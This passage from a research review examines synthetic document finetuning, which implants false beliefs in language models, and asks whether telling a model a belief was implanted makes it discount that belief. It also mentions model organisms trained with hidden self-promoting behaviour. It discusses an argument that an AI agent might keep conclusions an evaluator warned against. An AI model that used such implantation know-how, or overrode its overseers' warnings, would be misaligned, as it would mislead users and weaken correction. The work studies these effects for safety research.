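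The trace survived further training on all six sets mixed together. After 30 more passes, the probe could still tell the first set from the last about 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Training the model on an earlier set again moved that set to the recent end of the line. The researchers also found that differences in activation strength and in the model's confidence could not fully explain the probe's success.

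A model may not be able to use a trace in its own reasoning even if a probe can read it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fitted each probe on thousands of labelled aliases, which a model doesn't have in an ordinary conversation. They also showed that a model can learn to use the information. After being fine-tuned to say which of two training stages an alias came from, a model answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases held out of that fine-tuning. They do not claim that models use the trace without such training.

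The cake claim is also harder to trace to a training stage than the aliases. Each alias appeared in only one stage, but cakes appeared in both pretraining and the fabricated documents, so knowing when the model last trained on text about cakes would not reveal the source of each temperature. In a closer comparison, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included the same people in two stages and varied only the questions. A probe could identify which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed this signal completely.

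Developers can also use SDF to teach a model real news, so recent training is not always false. A notice could specify that the model's latest training was fabricated, but the model would still have to tell its newer beliefs from its older ones, and its training has probably never required it to do so.

Researchers can find some traces of an implanted belief only by comparing the trained model with a copy from before the training. Slocum and colleagues ran ordinary web text through a small Qwen model before and after synthetic document finetuning (SDF) and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When they had trained the model on fabricated documents alone, the difference contained clear signs of the implanted subject, even though the web text was unrelated to it. The trained model can't make this comparison because it has no access to the earlier version's activations.

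The lack of a record of the training documents is a good explanation for why a notice fails when it doesn't specify which belief is false. It explains less about the Llama models, because even without remembering any documents, they could have guessed the belief from the question that followed the notice.

### Lost contrary evidence

Even if the cake model discounts the figure of 450°F after being told that researchers implanted it, its answer will then depend on what else it learned about baking, which SDF may also have changed. If so, a notice should fail even when it names the claim, and supplying the missing evidence should help. This explanation doesn't apply to events after the knowledge cutoff, because the model had little contrary evidence about them to lose.

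Standard truth probes suggest that a model can represent an implanted claim as true. Slocum and colleagues fitted linear probes to activations from a middle layer of the trained Llama 70B model, to separate true from false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions. They then applied the probes to questions with two possible answers, one matching the implanted claim and one matching the real world. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. This happened at a high rate for most of the claims, though not for the most egregious ones.

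The probes suggest that the trained model treats the original fact as false, rather than as a weaker competing answer. However, they gave much the same result for models that were given the false claim in a persuasive system prompt. Those models' weights were unchanged, so they could not have lost the original knowledge. The probe result therefore shows which answer a model currently treats as true, but it can't show whether the knowledge behind the other answer is gone.

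Some contrary evidence survives SDF. The gravity model identified the inverse cube law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage, and Qwen3-32B recalled 350°F as common advice before choosing 450°F. The size of the change to the weights also suggests this. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a compact correction to add to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. They normally used a rank of 64, but a rank of 1 also implanted beliefs strongly when they trained for ten passes through the documents instead of one. A correction that simple seems more likely to change how the model uses its knowledge of cakes than to erase each piece of it.

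Lost evidence is a more plausible explanation when the fact is obscure. The original Llama knew the real result of the Kansas referendum, since the prompted copy could give it. The SDF copy never gave it in the published examples, and might have either lost it or failed to retrieve it.

Retraining could help tell these apart. Researchers could train the SDF copy on a few documents that report the real result, and do the same with a model that had never known it. If the SDF copy learned the result from far fewer documents, it would probably have kept some of the old knowledge in an unused form. Memory researchers have long tested for retained knowledge in a similar way, by comparing how quickly people relearn something they seem to have forgotten.

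If training on the fabricated data even partly erased a model's original confidence, a model that applied the mixing rule correctly would still return to a figure that is too high. An experimenter who knew only the original confidence would then wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the notice.

### A damaged sense of what is real

Reality drift, the tendency to treat unrelated invented things as real after SDF, could also help an implanted belief survive the notice. A model looking for independent evidence about traders and the Fibonacci sequence would be more likely to treat the invented Dr Marconi and her brain-imaging study as real. If this explanation is right, the model should also be too ready to accept false claims that researchers never implanted, and the notice should work better on a model they have protected against reality drift.

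Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured the drift in several models. They gave models sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They tested real things, well-known fiction and names they had made up, none of which were the subject of the training. SDF raised the chance Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter of being real from 1% to 55%. For the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, the chance rose from 3% to 53%.

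These figures come from models that the researchers trained to have hidden behaviours, such as promoting themselves or giving special weight to animal welfare. The documents were company messages, evaluation reports and news articles describing an AI model that behaves this way. They resemble an ordinary false fact less than articles about baking would. The measure also captures only the next word, before the model can reason, so a model that gives Harry Potter 55% might still correctly describe him as a character in a novel.

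Nutter and colleagues repeated the test with five false facts in the same Qwen model and found less drift. They report the average probability the model gives that real things are real, minus the average probability it gives that made-up things are real. A perfect score is 100 points.

| Qwen3-14B | Before training | Ordinary SDF | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between real and made-up things, hidden behaviours | 87 | 31 | 70 |
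| Gap between real and made-up things, false facts | 87 | 67 | 81 |
| Belief in the implanted false facts | 10 | 93 | 82 |

Their remedy is grafting, which trains the correction on the pretrained model, before developers have taught it to be an assistant, and then adds the correction to the weights of the finished assistant. Researchers usually apply SDF directly to the finished assistant. Grafting implanted the false facts slightly less strongly but with much less drift. The difference in belief does not explain the difference in drift. When the researchers compared the grafted model with an earlier stage of ordinary SDF at which belief was about equal (84 against 82), the gap for ordinary SDF was even smaller, at 60 points.

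Masked document tags, like those Slocum and colleagues use, also helped when Nutter and colleagues tried them. In the hidden-behaviour versions of Qwen3-14B, the average probability that made-up things were real fell from 58.8% to 27.7%, and for famous fiction from 51.7% to 25.7%. The intended hidden behaviours also fell by 12.8 points out of 100.

The Llama models in the notice test had learned their false claims from tagged documents mixed with ordinary web pages. If tags work in those models as they do in Qwen3-14B, reality drift was probably too mild to explain most of the beliefs that survived the notice. Slocum and colleagues did not measure the drift, so it may still have had a modest effect.

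Sutradhar and Roger measured drift in their 25 single-fact copies of Qwen3-8B. The average probability the models assigned to famous fictional things being real rose only from 0.2% to 6.3%. For invented things that were new to the model, such as the "Kessreth Treaty", it rose from 0.8% to 34.3%. Confidence in real things stayed at about 95% or above.

That pattern makes the explanation more relevant to plausible claims than the Harry Potter figure suggests. A model that has learned one false fact can still recognise Hogwarts as fiction, but it has become worse at telling whether unfamiliar names are real. The support for an implanted claim consists largely of such names, and the model has to assess them to judge whether the claim could be true.

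Linear probes show a somewhat different pattern. In the hidden-behaviour versions of Qwen3-14B, Nutter and colleagues found that the gap between real and made-up things shrank on this measure too, from 30 points to about 10, but mainly because real things came to look less real (from 76% to 60%). Made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. Such a model might be confused about what is real rather than more inclined to believe made-up things. That confusion could even make it more willing to give up a belief, so reality drift may not always protect an implant.

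A model can come to believe false documents without much of the drift. Nutter and colleagues took an early version of Qwen3-14B, trained it on documents that give an AI model a special concern for animal welfare, and then taught it to be an assistant. The resulting model gave the things those documents had invented about a 95% chance of being real. Its average for unrelated made-up things was only 5 points higher than that of a model trained without the documents. The researchers suspect that ordinary SDF disturbs something the model learned while becoming an assistant. They used far less assistant training than a commercial developer would, so the result may not hold exactly for commercial models.

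If the explanation is right, interpreting a test of discounting requires knowing how SDF was applied. A model that ignores a notice after ordinary SDF may do so because the training damaged its ability to judge what is real, in which case the result is weak evidence of how an undamaged model would treat the same notice.

### No sign of doubt

A model could still have the correct knowledge but never use it, because nothing about the implanted claim triggers doubt. It would answer a question about cakes the same way it answers one about the capital of France. A notice would then have to create that doubt. This explanation fits the finding that Qwen3-32B rarely reversed a position during a long chain of thought.

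Sutradhar and Roger looked for unspoken doubt with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into words. For each middle layer, they estimated the Jacobian, a table of how a small change in each activation there would affect each activation in the final layer. They used this table to convert the middle activations into the final layer's form, then applied the model's own last step, which turns such activations into a score for every possible token. The highest-scoring tokens suggest what the model is disposed to say at that point, even if it never says it.

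The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were on a list of words about falsity, such as "wrong", "mistaken" and "bogus". They averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B. The list also had 35 Chinese terms, because Qwen models often produce Chinese words in these layers. In one version of the test, they put a claim in the marked field of the prompt and took the reading just after the field ended, before the model read a question or wrote an answer.

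| Model and claim | Falsity words in the top ten, on average |
|---|---|
| Original model, true claim | 0.007 |
| Original model, false claim | 0.534 |
| SDF model, its own implanted claim | 0.006 |
| SDF model, a claim implanted in another copy | 0.324 |

When the original model read a false claim, words indicating falsity appeared in about half of the lists of ten. When an SDF model read its implanted claim, such words were as rare as when the original model read a true claim. By this measure, the SDF model was not internally rejecting the claim it accepted in its answers.

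An SDF model trained on one false fact still showed clear signs of rejecting the false facts implanted in other copies, so training had not removed its general ability to notice falsehoods. That ability may have weakened somewhat, since the model's average reading was lower than the original model's 0.534, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same claims.

Sutradhar and Roger got similar results when they made new lenses for models after training. This is evidence against the explanation that SDF changes how a model represents falsity, so that a lens made for the original model no longer works. They also found that training can reduce these signs more generally. When they placed false statements from another dataset directly in the system prompt, the original model had a reading of 1.74. Models that they had trained to accept facts in the marked field had readings of 0.31 to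 0.34, even though the statements were outside that field.

A low reading did not reliably predict how firmly a model would hold on to a claim. Sutradhar and Roger compared the readings with the results of their push-back conversations, in which a user objects twice. The two were unrelated in the model trained to accept facts in the marked field. The researchers also trained a version further by rewarding it for using a fact without citing the prompt, and this version gave up claims with higher readings more often (a correlation of −0.37). They did not report this comparison for the SDF models.

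The word list consists of words for falsehood, confusion and error, so it is suited to detecting when a model treats a claim as wrong. But a notice of origin can undercut the evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false, and the right response is then to treat the claim as unsupported. A model that did so might tend to output "unverified", "unclear" or "allegedly", none of which is on the English list. To study discounting, researchers would need a second list of words for doubt that falls short of denial.

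The lens and the adversarial probes measure different things, so the lens results do not necessarily conflict with the finding that probes could tell most implanted falsehoods from true statements. A probe can use any consistent difference in the activations, including one left by the style of the documents, while the lens counts only differences that push the model towards words for falsity. A probe can therefore separate an implanted claim from ordinary knowledge even if the model does not represent the claim as false. The experiments also used different models, and Slocum and colleagues implanted 40 claims at once instead of one.

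### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations could hold at once. A model that has no record of where it learned a claim, and has lost much of the evidence against it, would have little basis for doubting it. Reality drift could also make the invented support look sound. How much each explanation contributes probably depends on the claim. A model can easily lose the real result of one referendum, and it has little evidence to contradict a claim about an unfamiliar event. But the evidence against a false law of gravity is so extensive that the model is more likely to have failed to use it than to have lost it.

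It is disputed whether the model still has the evidence it needs to discount the belief. If it has lost that evidence, no amount of reasoning would return it to its original answer of 350°F. A good enough notice might prompt the model to use the evidence if it still has it but has not doubted the implanted belief.

An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one obstacle at a time. Researchers would implant the same false claims in copies of one model, using ordinary SDF for some copies and grafting for the others, and stop training when both groups held the claims equally firmly. They would then ask each copy how probable each claim is, before and after telling it how they had made the documents and that they had chosen the claim by tossing a coin.

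| Possible reason the belief survives | Change that should make the notice more effective |
|---|---|
| The model can't tell which belief the notice refers to | Name the claim instead of referring to "a belief" |
| It has lost its contrary evidence | Give it facts that the original model knew about the subject |
| Its sense of what is real is damaged | Implant the claim by grafting |
| It has the evidence but registers no doubt | Ask it to list reasons the claim might be false before it answers |

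The facts in the second row would have to leave out the answer itself. For the cake claim, they might describe how quickly sugar browns at different temperatures. The researchers would also need to give copies of the model the same facts, or the same request for reasons, without the notice. Models readily change their answers to match information in a prompt, so without this comparison a return to 350°F would show only that the new information had changed the answer. The evidence for discounting would be how much further confidence in the implanted belief falls when the notice is included.

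Lens readings taken before and after the notice would help show where the failure occurs, which the model's answers alone can't do. If words of doubt appeared in the middle layers but the model still recommended 450°F, it would have registered the problem without acting on it. If no such words appeared even after a notice that named the claim, the model would have failed earlier, in connecting the notice to its belief about cakes.

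## How people respond when told a belief was planted in them

Psychologists who deceive participants in an experiment normally have to tell them the truth afterwards, in a debriefing. This is much like a notice of origin, because participants learn that the experimenters caused something they now believe. Psychologists have measured the effects of debriefing for fifty years, and their results offer a standard for judging language models. People often keep part of the false belief, and how much they keep depends on what the experimenters explain.

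### Scores decided at random

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. The experimenters told each participant that she had done well or badly, regardless of her answers. In the debriefing, they explained that they had fixed her result in advance, at random. Participants understood and accepted this, but the false result still influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future.

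The two experiments involved 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. In the second experiment, observers watched the test and overheard the debriefing, and their impressions of the person taking the test also persisted, so vanity or hurt pride can't be the whole explanation.

This debriefing is almost a pure undercutting defeater, since someone who was falsely told that she had succeeded might really be good at the task. Participants were randomly assigned their scores, so the "successful" and "unsuccessful" groups should be equally able on average. If everyone discounted the score completely, the groups' average self-ratings would match. Any remaining gap measures how far the debriefing failed, even if researchers don't know any participant's real ability. Researchers could measure discounting in models the same way, by implanting a claim in some copies and a contrary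 claim in others, then comparing the copies' confidence after giving them the same notice.

Ross and colleagues also tried a fuller "process" debriefing, which explained that such impressions tend to outlast the evidence for them, and this generally eliminated the false self-assessments. They suspected that the impressions persisted because of biased attribution, meaning a biased search for causes. A participant who hears that she did well might explain it by remembering that her friends always confide in her. The memory is genuine and remains after she learns that the score was random, although she would never have counted it as a sign of skill without the false score. Once she knows how this happens, she can discount the explanation along with the score.

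The Fibonacci model would have a similar problem if it still believed in the invented brain-imaging study after being told that a belief had been implanted. A process debriefing for a model would explain that supporting details from the same documents can make a false belief seem well founded even after the model learns where the belief came from.

Debriefing doesn't always undo an experiment's effects. In a later dissertation, Miketta found that threats to participants' self-image had unwanted effects that lasted a day or longer despite debriefing. In another experiment, other players seemed to exclude participants from a virtual ball game, and even the supposedly most effective type of debriefing did not restore their mood. But a bad mood can outlast the belief that caused it, so these results are weaker evidence about whether people discount planted beliefs than the suicide-note experiments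 are.

### A cause withdrawn from a story

In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), American psychology students read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. Some read that flammable materials had been carelessly stored in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. A control group read that the closet was empty but never read about the materials. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the misled readers mentioned the materials more often when they explained the fire, a large difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. The paper reports five experiments, averaging 49 participants each.

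After reading a false message about the cause of a fire, readers who were corrected immediately made just as many inferences from it as readers who were corrected later. Researchers had previously thought that such messages keep their influence because readers draw conclusions before the correction arrives, then fail to find and revise them all. If so, an immediate correction should have worked better, because it leaves less to revise. Johnson and Seifert found that giving readers another cause for the fire could reduce the false message's influence.

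A correction leaves a gap in the story that a different cause, such as arson, can fill. Without one, the reader has to explain why the fire involved explosions when the closet was empty. The cake model can replace its implanted temperature with 350°F, but a model that gives up a belief about a recent event may have nothing to replace it with.

In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the experiment online with 44 French-speaking adults, 21 of whom read the false message. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four answers by plausibility. One of the four answers fitted the false message. The misled readers gave these answers an average of 21.7 points out of 60, and the control group gave them 15.8, close to the 15 that an even split would give. The effect, 0.69 standard deviations, was less than half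 as large as in the original, and with so few participants the true size could be anywhere from very small to large.

Laurent and colleagues also discuss a conflicting result from Connor Desai and Reimers, whose control readers received a correction that mentioned the paint and gas cylinders supposedly in the closet. Both groups referred to the false cause equally often. Either the correction had worked, or reading about paint and gas had suggested that cause to the control readers. A notice that names an implanted claim also repeats it, so researchers should give the same notice to an unaltered model to measure the effect of repetition alone.

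### Childhood events that never happened

Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, tried to implant false beliefs about their own childhoods in 52 participants. With the parents' help, they chose two plausible events for each participant that had not happened, such as getting lost or being in a car accident. Over several interviews, they presented these and two real events as if all four had happened. Some interviewers used mild suggestion, saying little more than that the parents had described the events. Others used heavy suggestion, adding guided imagery, encouraging any details participants produced and urging them to try harder to remember. By the third interview, participants had false memories in 27% of cases with mild suggestion and 56% with heavy suggestion.

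The researchers then tried to reverse the memories without saying which were false. According to the University of Portsmouth (2021), they first reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's story, and asked where their memory of each of the four events came from. They then explained that repeated attempts to recall something can create a false memory, and asked participants to reconsider the events with that in mind. False memory rates fell to about 15% and 25%, and true memories were less affected. After a year the rate was 5%, but by then participants had received a full debriefing and had had time to talk to their families.

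Belief fell less than memory did. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) found that about 60% of the participants who had received heavy suggestion still accepted after both steps that the false event had happened. Many had apparently gone from "I remember getting lost" to "I suppose I got lost." That may have been reasonable. The explanations gave them grounds to distrust their memories, but as far as they knew, their parents had still reported the events, and parents are usually good witnesses to their children's lives.

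General information about false memories affected these participants much more than general information about SDF affected the models that Slocum and colleagues tested. But the participants had an easier task, because the interviewers asked them where each of four particular memories had come from.

A later attempt to reverse false memories with similar information failed. In *Trained but still tricked* (2025), Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues asked participants, mostly students, which of 20 childhood events had happened to them. A week later, the researchers showed participants five events they had supposedly confirmed, though each participant had denied one of them. In a third session, about half of the 276 remaining participants learned about sources of memory and false memories, and practised telling apart what they had seen, heard and imagined. The others learned about playing musical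 instruments and played Tetris. All participants then rated the five events again. Finally, the researchers told them that one event was false and asked them to identify it.

| | Training about memory | Unrelated training |
|---|---|---|
| Reported believing or remembering the false event | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| Picked out the false event when told there was one | 69.3% | 61.9% |

Both groups identified the false event far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. But about three quarters of the participants had never believed the event, and their correct answers alone could account for the whole result. The percentages therefore don't show that people who believed the false event could recognise it as the planted one. Participants who picked a true event by mistake were about as confident as those who chose correctly.

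Bücken and colleagues suggest that the training may have been too easy, or had too many parts for participants to apply. The false suggestion may also have seemed to come from the participants themselves, so a lesson about being misled by other people gave them little reason to suspect it. A model trained with SDF is in a similar position, because it states the implanted claim as its own knowledge and there is no relative or interviewer to trace the claim back to.

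A debriefing can also name the false event and explain where it came from. Greene and colleagues debriefed 123 participants this way after suggesting that they had been lost in a shopping centre as children. Bücken and colleagues cite that study as evidence that people can retract even detailed false memories after a careful debriefing.

### Remembering without believing

The psychologist Jean Piaget had a vivid memory of his nanny fighting off a man who tried to kidnap him. He later learned that she had invented the attack, but he could still picture it. Psychologists call this a nonbelieved memory.

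In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (2012), Clark, Nash and colleagues filmed participants imitating simple actions, then showed them doctored recordings in which they seemed to perform extra ones. When the researchers later told them which actions were fake, the participants' belief that they had performed those actions fell, but some of the memory-like experience remained.

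A model might similarly keep producing details about Dr Marconi after it has stopped treating her discovery as real. A researcher who counts every answer containing such details as belief will miss the change. The researcher could separately ask the model what it associates with the discovery and how likely the discovery is to be real.

### Measurements worth borrowing

The experiments on people usually measure degrees of belief. In Bücken and colleagues' study, participants rated their belief in each event from 1 to 8, so the average would fall if ratings dropped from 8 to 5, even though both ratings could count as a false belief. The Llama notice test measured the belief rate but not the degree of belief. Researchers could adapt Laurent and colleagues' points method by asking a model to divide ten points among four oven temperatures before and after a notice.

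A control group that never received the false information is just as useful. The false message added only about six of the 21.7 points that misled French readers gave to answers about flammable materials, but without a control group, the full 21.7 would look like a strong effect of the message. In the main notice test on Llama, the comparison models had the false claim in their prompts, so they could not serve as this kind of control. An unaltered model with no false claim in its prompt would show how often a model chooses the false answer anyway.

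The control group should also receive the warning, because warnings can weaken true beliefs. Bücken and colleagues describe an experiment by Szpitalak and colleagues in which people who had not been misled gave fewer correct answers after a warning about misinformation. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect. If a notice lowers the cake model's confidence in 450°F and in the boiling point of water equally, it has made the model more doubtful in general, and the model has not discounted the one belief because it was implanted.

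Comparing several debriefings can show which part of an explanation matters. Ross and colleagues did this by telling some participants only that their scores were random, and giving others an explanation of perseverance as well. Slocum and colleagues compared increasingly explicit warnings, but the fullest one combined information about the belief's cause with a request to question deeply held beliefs. An experiment with models could keep the request fixed and vary only the explanation of how the belief arose.

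### Limits of the comparison

People usually remember the episode in which someone misled them. A participant in the suicide-note experiment can recall hearing her score, so when she learns that it was random, she knows what to discount. Readers of the warehouse story can recall both the false message and the correction. A model may be unable to recall its training documents, even if its activations contain traces of them, so it may be unable to identify which belief a notice about fabricated training data refers to.

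Each Llama model also trained on 40,000 documents supporting its claim, while the readers saw one false message and the test-takers received one false result. If a model keeps more of its belief than a person does, the repetition may be the reason. A fairer comparison would use models trained on just enough documents to match people's confidence before their debriefing.

Participants also had little knowledge that contradicted the false information. Few people know how well they can judge suicide notes, and nobody knew the cause of the warehouse fire before reading about it. These cases are closer to claims about events after a model's knowledge cutoff than to the cake claim. Bücken and colleagues' participants did have earlier beliefs about the false event, since they had all denied it. Those who were less sure of their denial were more likely to later describe the event in detail as something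 that had happened to them.

Models have some advantages over people as subjects. Studies that implant a childhood memory of getting lost rely on parents to confirm that it never happened. Parents can forget, so a few of the "false" memories may be true. Researchers who implant a claim in a model by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) know exactly what they added. They can also tell one copy of the model that the claim was implanted and not tell an identical copy. With people, they can only compare different individuals, or the same person before and after she is told, and she may have changed her mind for some other reason.

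## What a kept or a dropped belief shows about a model's reasoning

Whether a language model keeps or drops a belief after being told it was implanted doesn't by itself show how the model reasons, because several quite different processes could produce either answer. If researchers tell the cake model that they implanted its belief in baking at 450°F, it might still recommend that temperature even if it can do causal-validity reasoning. It might also go back to 350°F without reasoning from the cause of the belief to its credibility.

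### When a model keeps the belief

To get from "it kept the belief" to "it can't reason about causes", a researcher needs four premises:

1. The model understood what the notice implies about the belief.
2. It trusted the notice.
3. It applied the notice to this belief.
4. It had the means to revise, which include other evidence to fall back on and a way to express the change.

If any of them is false, a model that reasons well about causes could still answer 450°F.

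Understanding is the easiest to check. Researchers could ask the cake model whether 40,000 documents are good evidence for a temperature if their writers chose it by tossing a coin. When Slocum and colleagues asked the Llama models about disclaimers, the models recognised them, so they could probably understand a notice too. Researchers can use a separate question to test whether the models also see that the notice undermines a belief they already hold.

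Whether a model trusts a notice of origin is harder to check, because the notice is a claim about the model's own situation. Sutradhar and Roger put claims of this kind in a model's prompt to see whether they would change its behaviour in staged scenarios. They recorded only its behaviour and did not claim that it believed the claims, since it might have been going along with the prompt. A model could also reply politely to a notice it thinks is probably false. Researchers can ask it how likely the notice is to be true. If the cake model thinks the notice is probably false, it can reasonably go on recommending 450°F.

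A model may also accept a notice without connecting it to the right belief. When Slocum and colleagues asked models once what they had recently learned, the models struggled to name the implanted subject. A second model that didn't know the subject could help them find it over a four-turn conversation. Naming the subject doesn't show that a model doubts the belief, but the result suggests that a single answer can understate what a model can work out about its training.

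A model may be unable to revise its belief because SDF has damaged the other evidence, or because the scoring discards answers that take no side. High confidence can also hide a change. Agolli describes a study in which a model readily switched its answer after contrary advice when its confidence was below a certain level, but abruptly became resistant above that level. A notice could therefore make the cake model less sure of 450°F without changing its answer. In the same study, showing a model its own earlier answer made it more confident, so a researcher who asks about cakes, gives the notice and then asks again in the same conversation may be making the belief harder to shift. Asking for a probability in a new conversation would be safer.

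### Having an ability and using it

Even when all four premises hold, a kept belief shows only that the model failed to revise it on that occasion. The model may still be able to revise such a belief.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether models that recognise contrary evidence also act on it. A program generates conversations about invented things, such as "Kitylu" and "Atool", so that models can't answer from what they already know. Each conversation sets out general rules that allow exceptions, then adds one fact at a time. After each new fact, the researchers asked the model whether a conclusion held ("yes", "no" or "unknown"). In the conversations used for the results below, they then asked whether the fact had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference. The program works out the right answers from the rules.

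The first two columns of results concern facts that weakened a conclusion the model had just accepted. The last column concerns facts that sounded negative but made no difference, because an earlier fact had already defeated the conclusion.

| Model | Called a weakening fact "weakening" | Gave the right answer about the conclusion | Called a fact that made no difference "weakening" |
|---|---|---|---|
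| GPT-5-mini | 95% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85% | 15% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 31% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking first | 71% | 87% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64% | 4% | 13% |

GPT-5-mini recognised nearly all the facts that weakened a conclusion, but it gave the right answer about the conclusion only a fifth of the time in those cases, compared with 87% when new facts supported the conclusion. It rarely labelled other facts as weakening, so the label seems to reflect some grasp of the evidence.

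Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, called negative-sounding facts "weakening" about equally often whether or not they mattered, so it may just have reacted to negative words. It also answered "unknown" very often in these conversations, so in some of its wrong answers it may have dropped the conclusion rather than kept it.

The order of the questions also affects the results. Sadhu and colleagues had asked about the conclusion first, so a model might have chosen its label to fit an answer it had already given. When they reversed the order for six models, the share of weakening facts labelled correctly fell from 97% to 26% for Gemma-4-31B and from 80% to 41% for Qwen3-32B. All six still handled supporting facts better than weakening ones, though the difference for Gemma-4-31B was small in both orders. The researchers conclude that these models fail to revise whether or not they can label the evidence,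 which weakens the idea that the models understood the evidence and ignored it. They did not repeat the test on GPT-5-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, the two models with the widest gaps between label and answer.

Qwen3-32B provides the clearest evidence that a model can have an ability without using it. It gave the right answer after 31% of the weakening facts with its thinking mode off, and after 87% with it on. A researcher who had tested it only with thinking off might have decided that it couldn't revise its conclusions. Thinking doesn't always close the gap, however, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and still shows one.

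Slocum and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not dislodge implanted beliefs from Qwen3-32B, but they had not told the model that the beliefs were implanted. Sadhu and colleagues tested conclusions that the model had reached a few turns earlier from rules still in the conversation, so it did not have to question anything in its weights. Most of the new facts also counted directly against the conclusion or one of the steps leading to it. Some conversations included competing sources, but the researchers ranked them, so the model did not have to work out which was more likely to be right. The experiment shows that models can give answers that conflict with their own judgment of the evidence. It is not yet known whether this explains why implanted beliefs persist after a model is told they were implanted.

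### Its own belief and another model's

A model needs only a general principle to reason about the cause of someone else's belief. To reason about the cause of its own belief, it also has to treat something it takes for granted as a claim that might be false. It could know the principle and still fail to do this.

Researchers could distinguish these two possibilities by telling the cake model a story about a different model. In the story, a team tosses a coin to choose between two names for a remote river, writes thousands of documents that use the chosen name, and trains a model on them. The researchers then ask the cake model how confident that model should be about the river's name. If the cake model answers "no more than before the training" but keeps its own belief in 450°F after an equivalent notice, it knows the principle and has failed to apply it to itself. If it gets the story wrong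 too, the case that it lacks the ability is stronger. The story should not be about cakes, because the cake model might reply that the other model is right to believe in 450°F.

Research on how well models can report on themselves has had mixed results. Agolli describes an experiment by Lindsey, who inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal states and asked whether the model noticed anything. The most capable models succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. In another study that Agolli cites, models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same behaviour, though only on simple tasks. Both results concern what a model is doing now, and working out where one of its beliefs came from is a different and possibly harder task.

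### Keeping a belief while judging it unjustified

The cake model might agree that its belief came from fabricated documents and that such documents can't support a claim about baking temperature, yet still believe that cakes bake at 450°F. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it. Agolli argues that an AI agent in this condition may be doing something right, even though it looks like a failure of reasoning.

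In Agolli's main example, an agent studies a software library and correctly concludes that attackers could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, though it hasn't found a mistake in this one. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified but keeps it. A designer might prevent this with a rule, which Agolli calls a veto, that withdraws every conclusion the agent judges unjustified. If warnings are usually right and the agent can't tell which ones are wrong, the veto is the best policy. Agolli objects that the process that decides whether to keep a conclusion may use information that the agent's self-assessment can't access.

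Agolli illustrates this with 1,000 conclusions that have drawn a warning, 900 of which rest on unsound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and giving up a conclusion scores nothing. An agent scores 0 if it gives them all up and −800 if it keeps them all. Suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 sound ones and 45 unsound ones, for a score of 50.

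A fuller version gives the self-assessment its own check, so that it judges 920 of the 1,000 conclusions correctly. It rejects 101 of the 140 that the agent keeps, but 57 of those 101 are sound, so letting it veto conclusions would lower the score from 50 to 37. A veto matters only where the agent and its self-assessment disagree, and most of the self-assessment's mistakes are in those cases. Agolli recommends checking the disputed conclusions rather than automatically withdrawing them, since 44 of the 101 are unsound, compared with only one of the 39 that the self-assessment approves.

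This argument does little to justify the cake model in keeping its belief. With the numbers in Agolli's example, keeping a conclusion makes sense only if the signal is more than nine times as likely to accompany sound reasoning as unsound reasoning. The model's confidence could be such a signal, but SDF can raise confidence in a claim whether or not the claim is true. High confidence in 450°F therefore gives the model no reason to think that this warning is one of the mistaken ones. The argument is stronger when someone falsely tells a model that a belief from its ordinary training was implanted. Confidence from ordinary training carries some information about the truth, so a model that keeps the belief despite the notice may be using good evidence that it can't describe.

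Agolli cites evidence that models contain information about their errors that they don't report. In one study, a classifier that read a model's internal states separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model directly gave a score of 0.74. Such studies look for a signal of whether an answer is correct, but Agolli's argument needs a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. Agolli concedes that nobody has shown that a current system has such a signal, uses it after a credible warning, and can't draw on it when assessing itself.

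A model may assert a claim under one prompt and disown it under another simply because the prompts differ, so inconsistent answers are not enough to show akrasia either. On Agolli's account, the model must use the belief as a premise in further reasoning, and its negative judgement of the belief must affect how it reports it. The cake model would come close if it set an oven controller to 450°F and added a comment asking someone to check the figure. Its belief rate would be the same as before the notice, but the comment would be good evidence that it had understood the notice and applied it to the right belief.

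### When a model drops the belief

If the cake model goes back to 350°F after the notice, it may have worked out that the documents were poor evidence. It may also have been role-playing or doing what the researcher seemed to want. If the claim were less plausible, the model may have rejected it because of its content once anything prompted it to reconsider.

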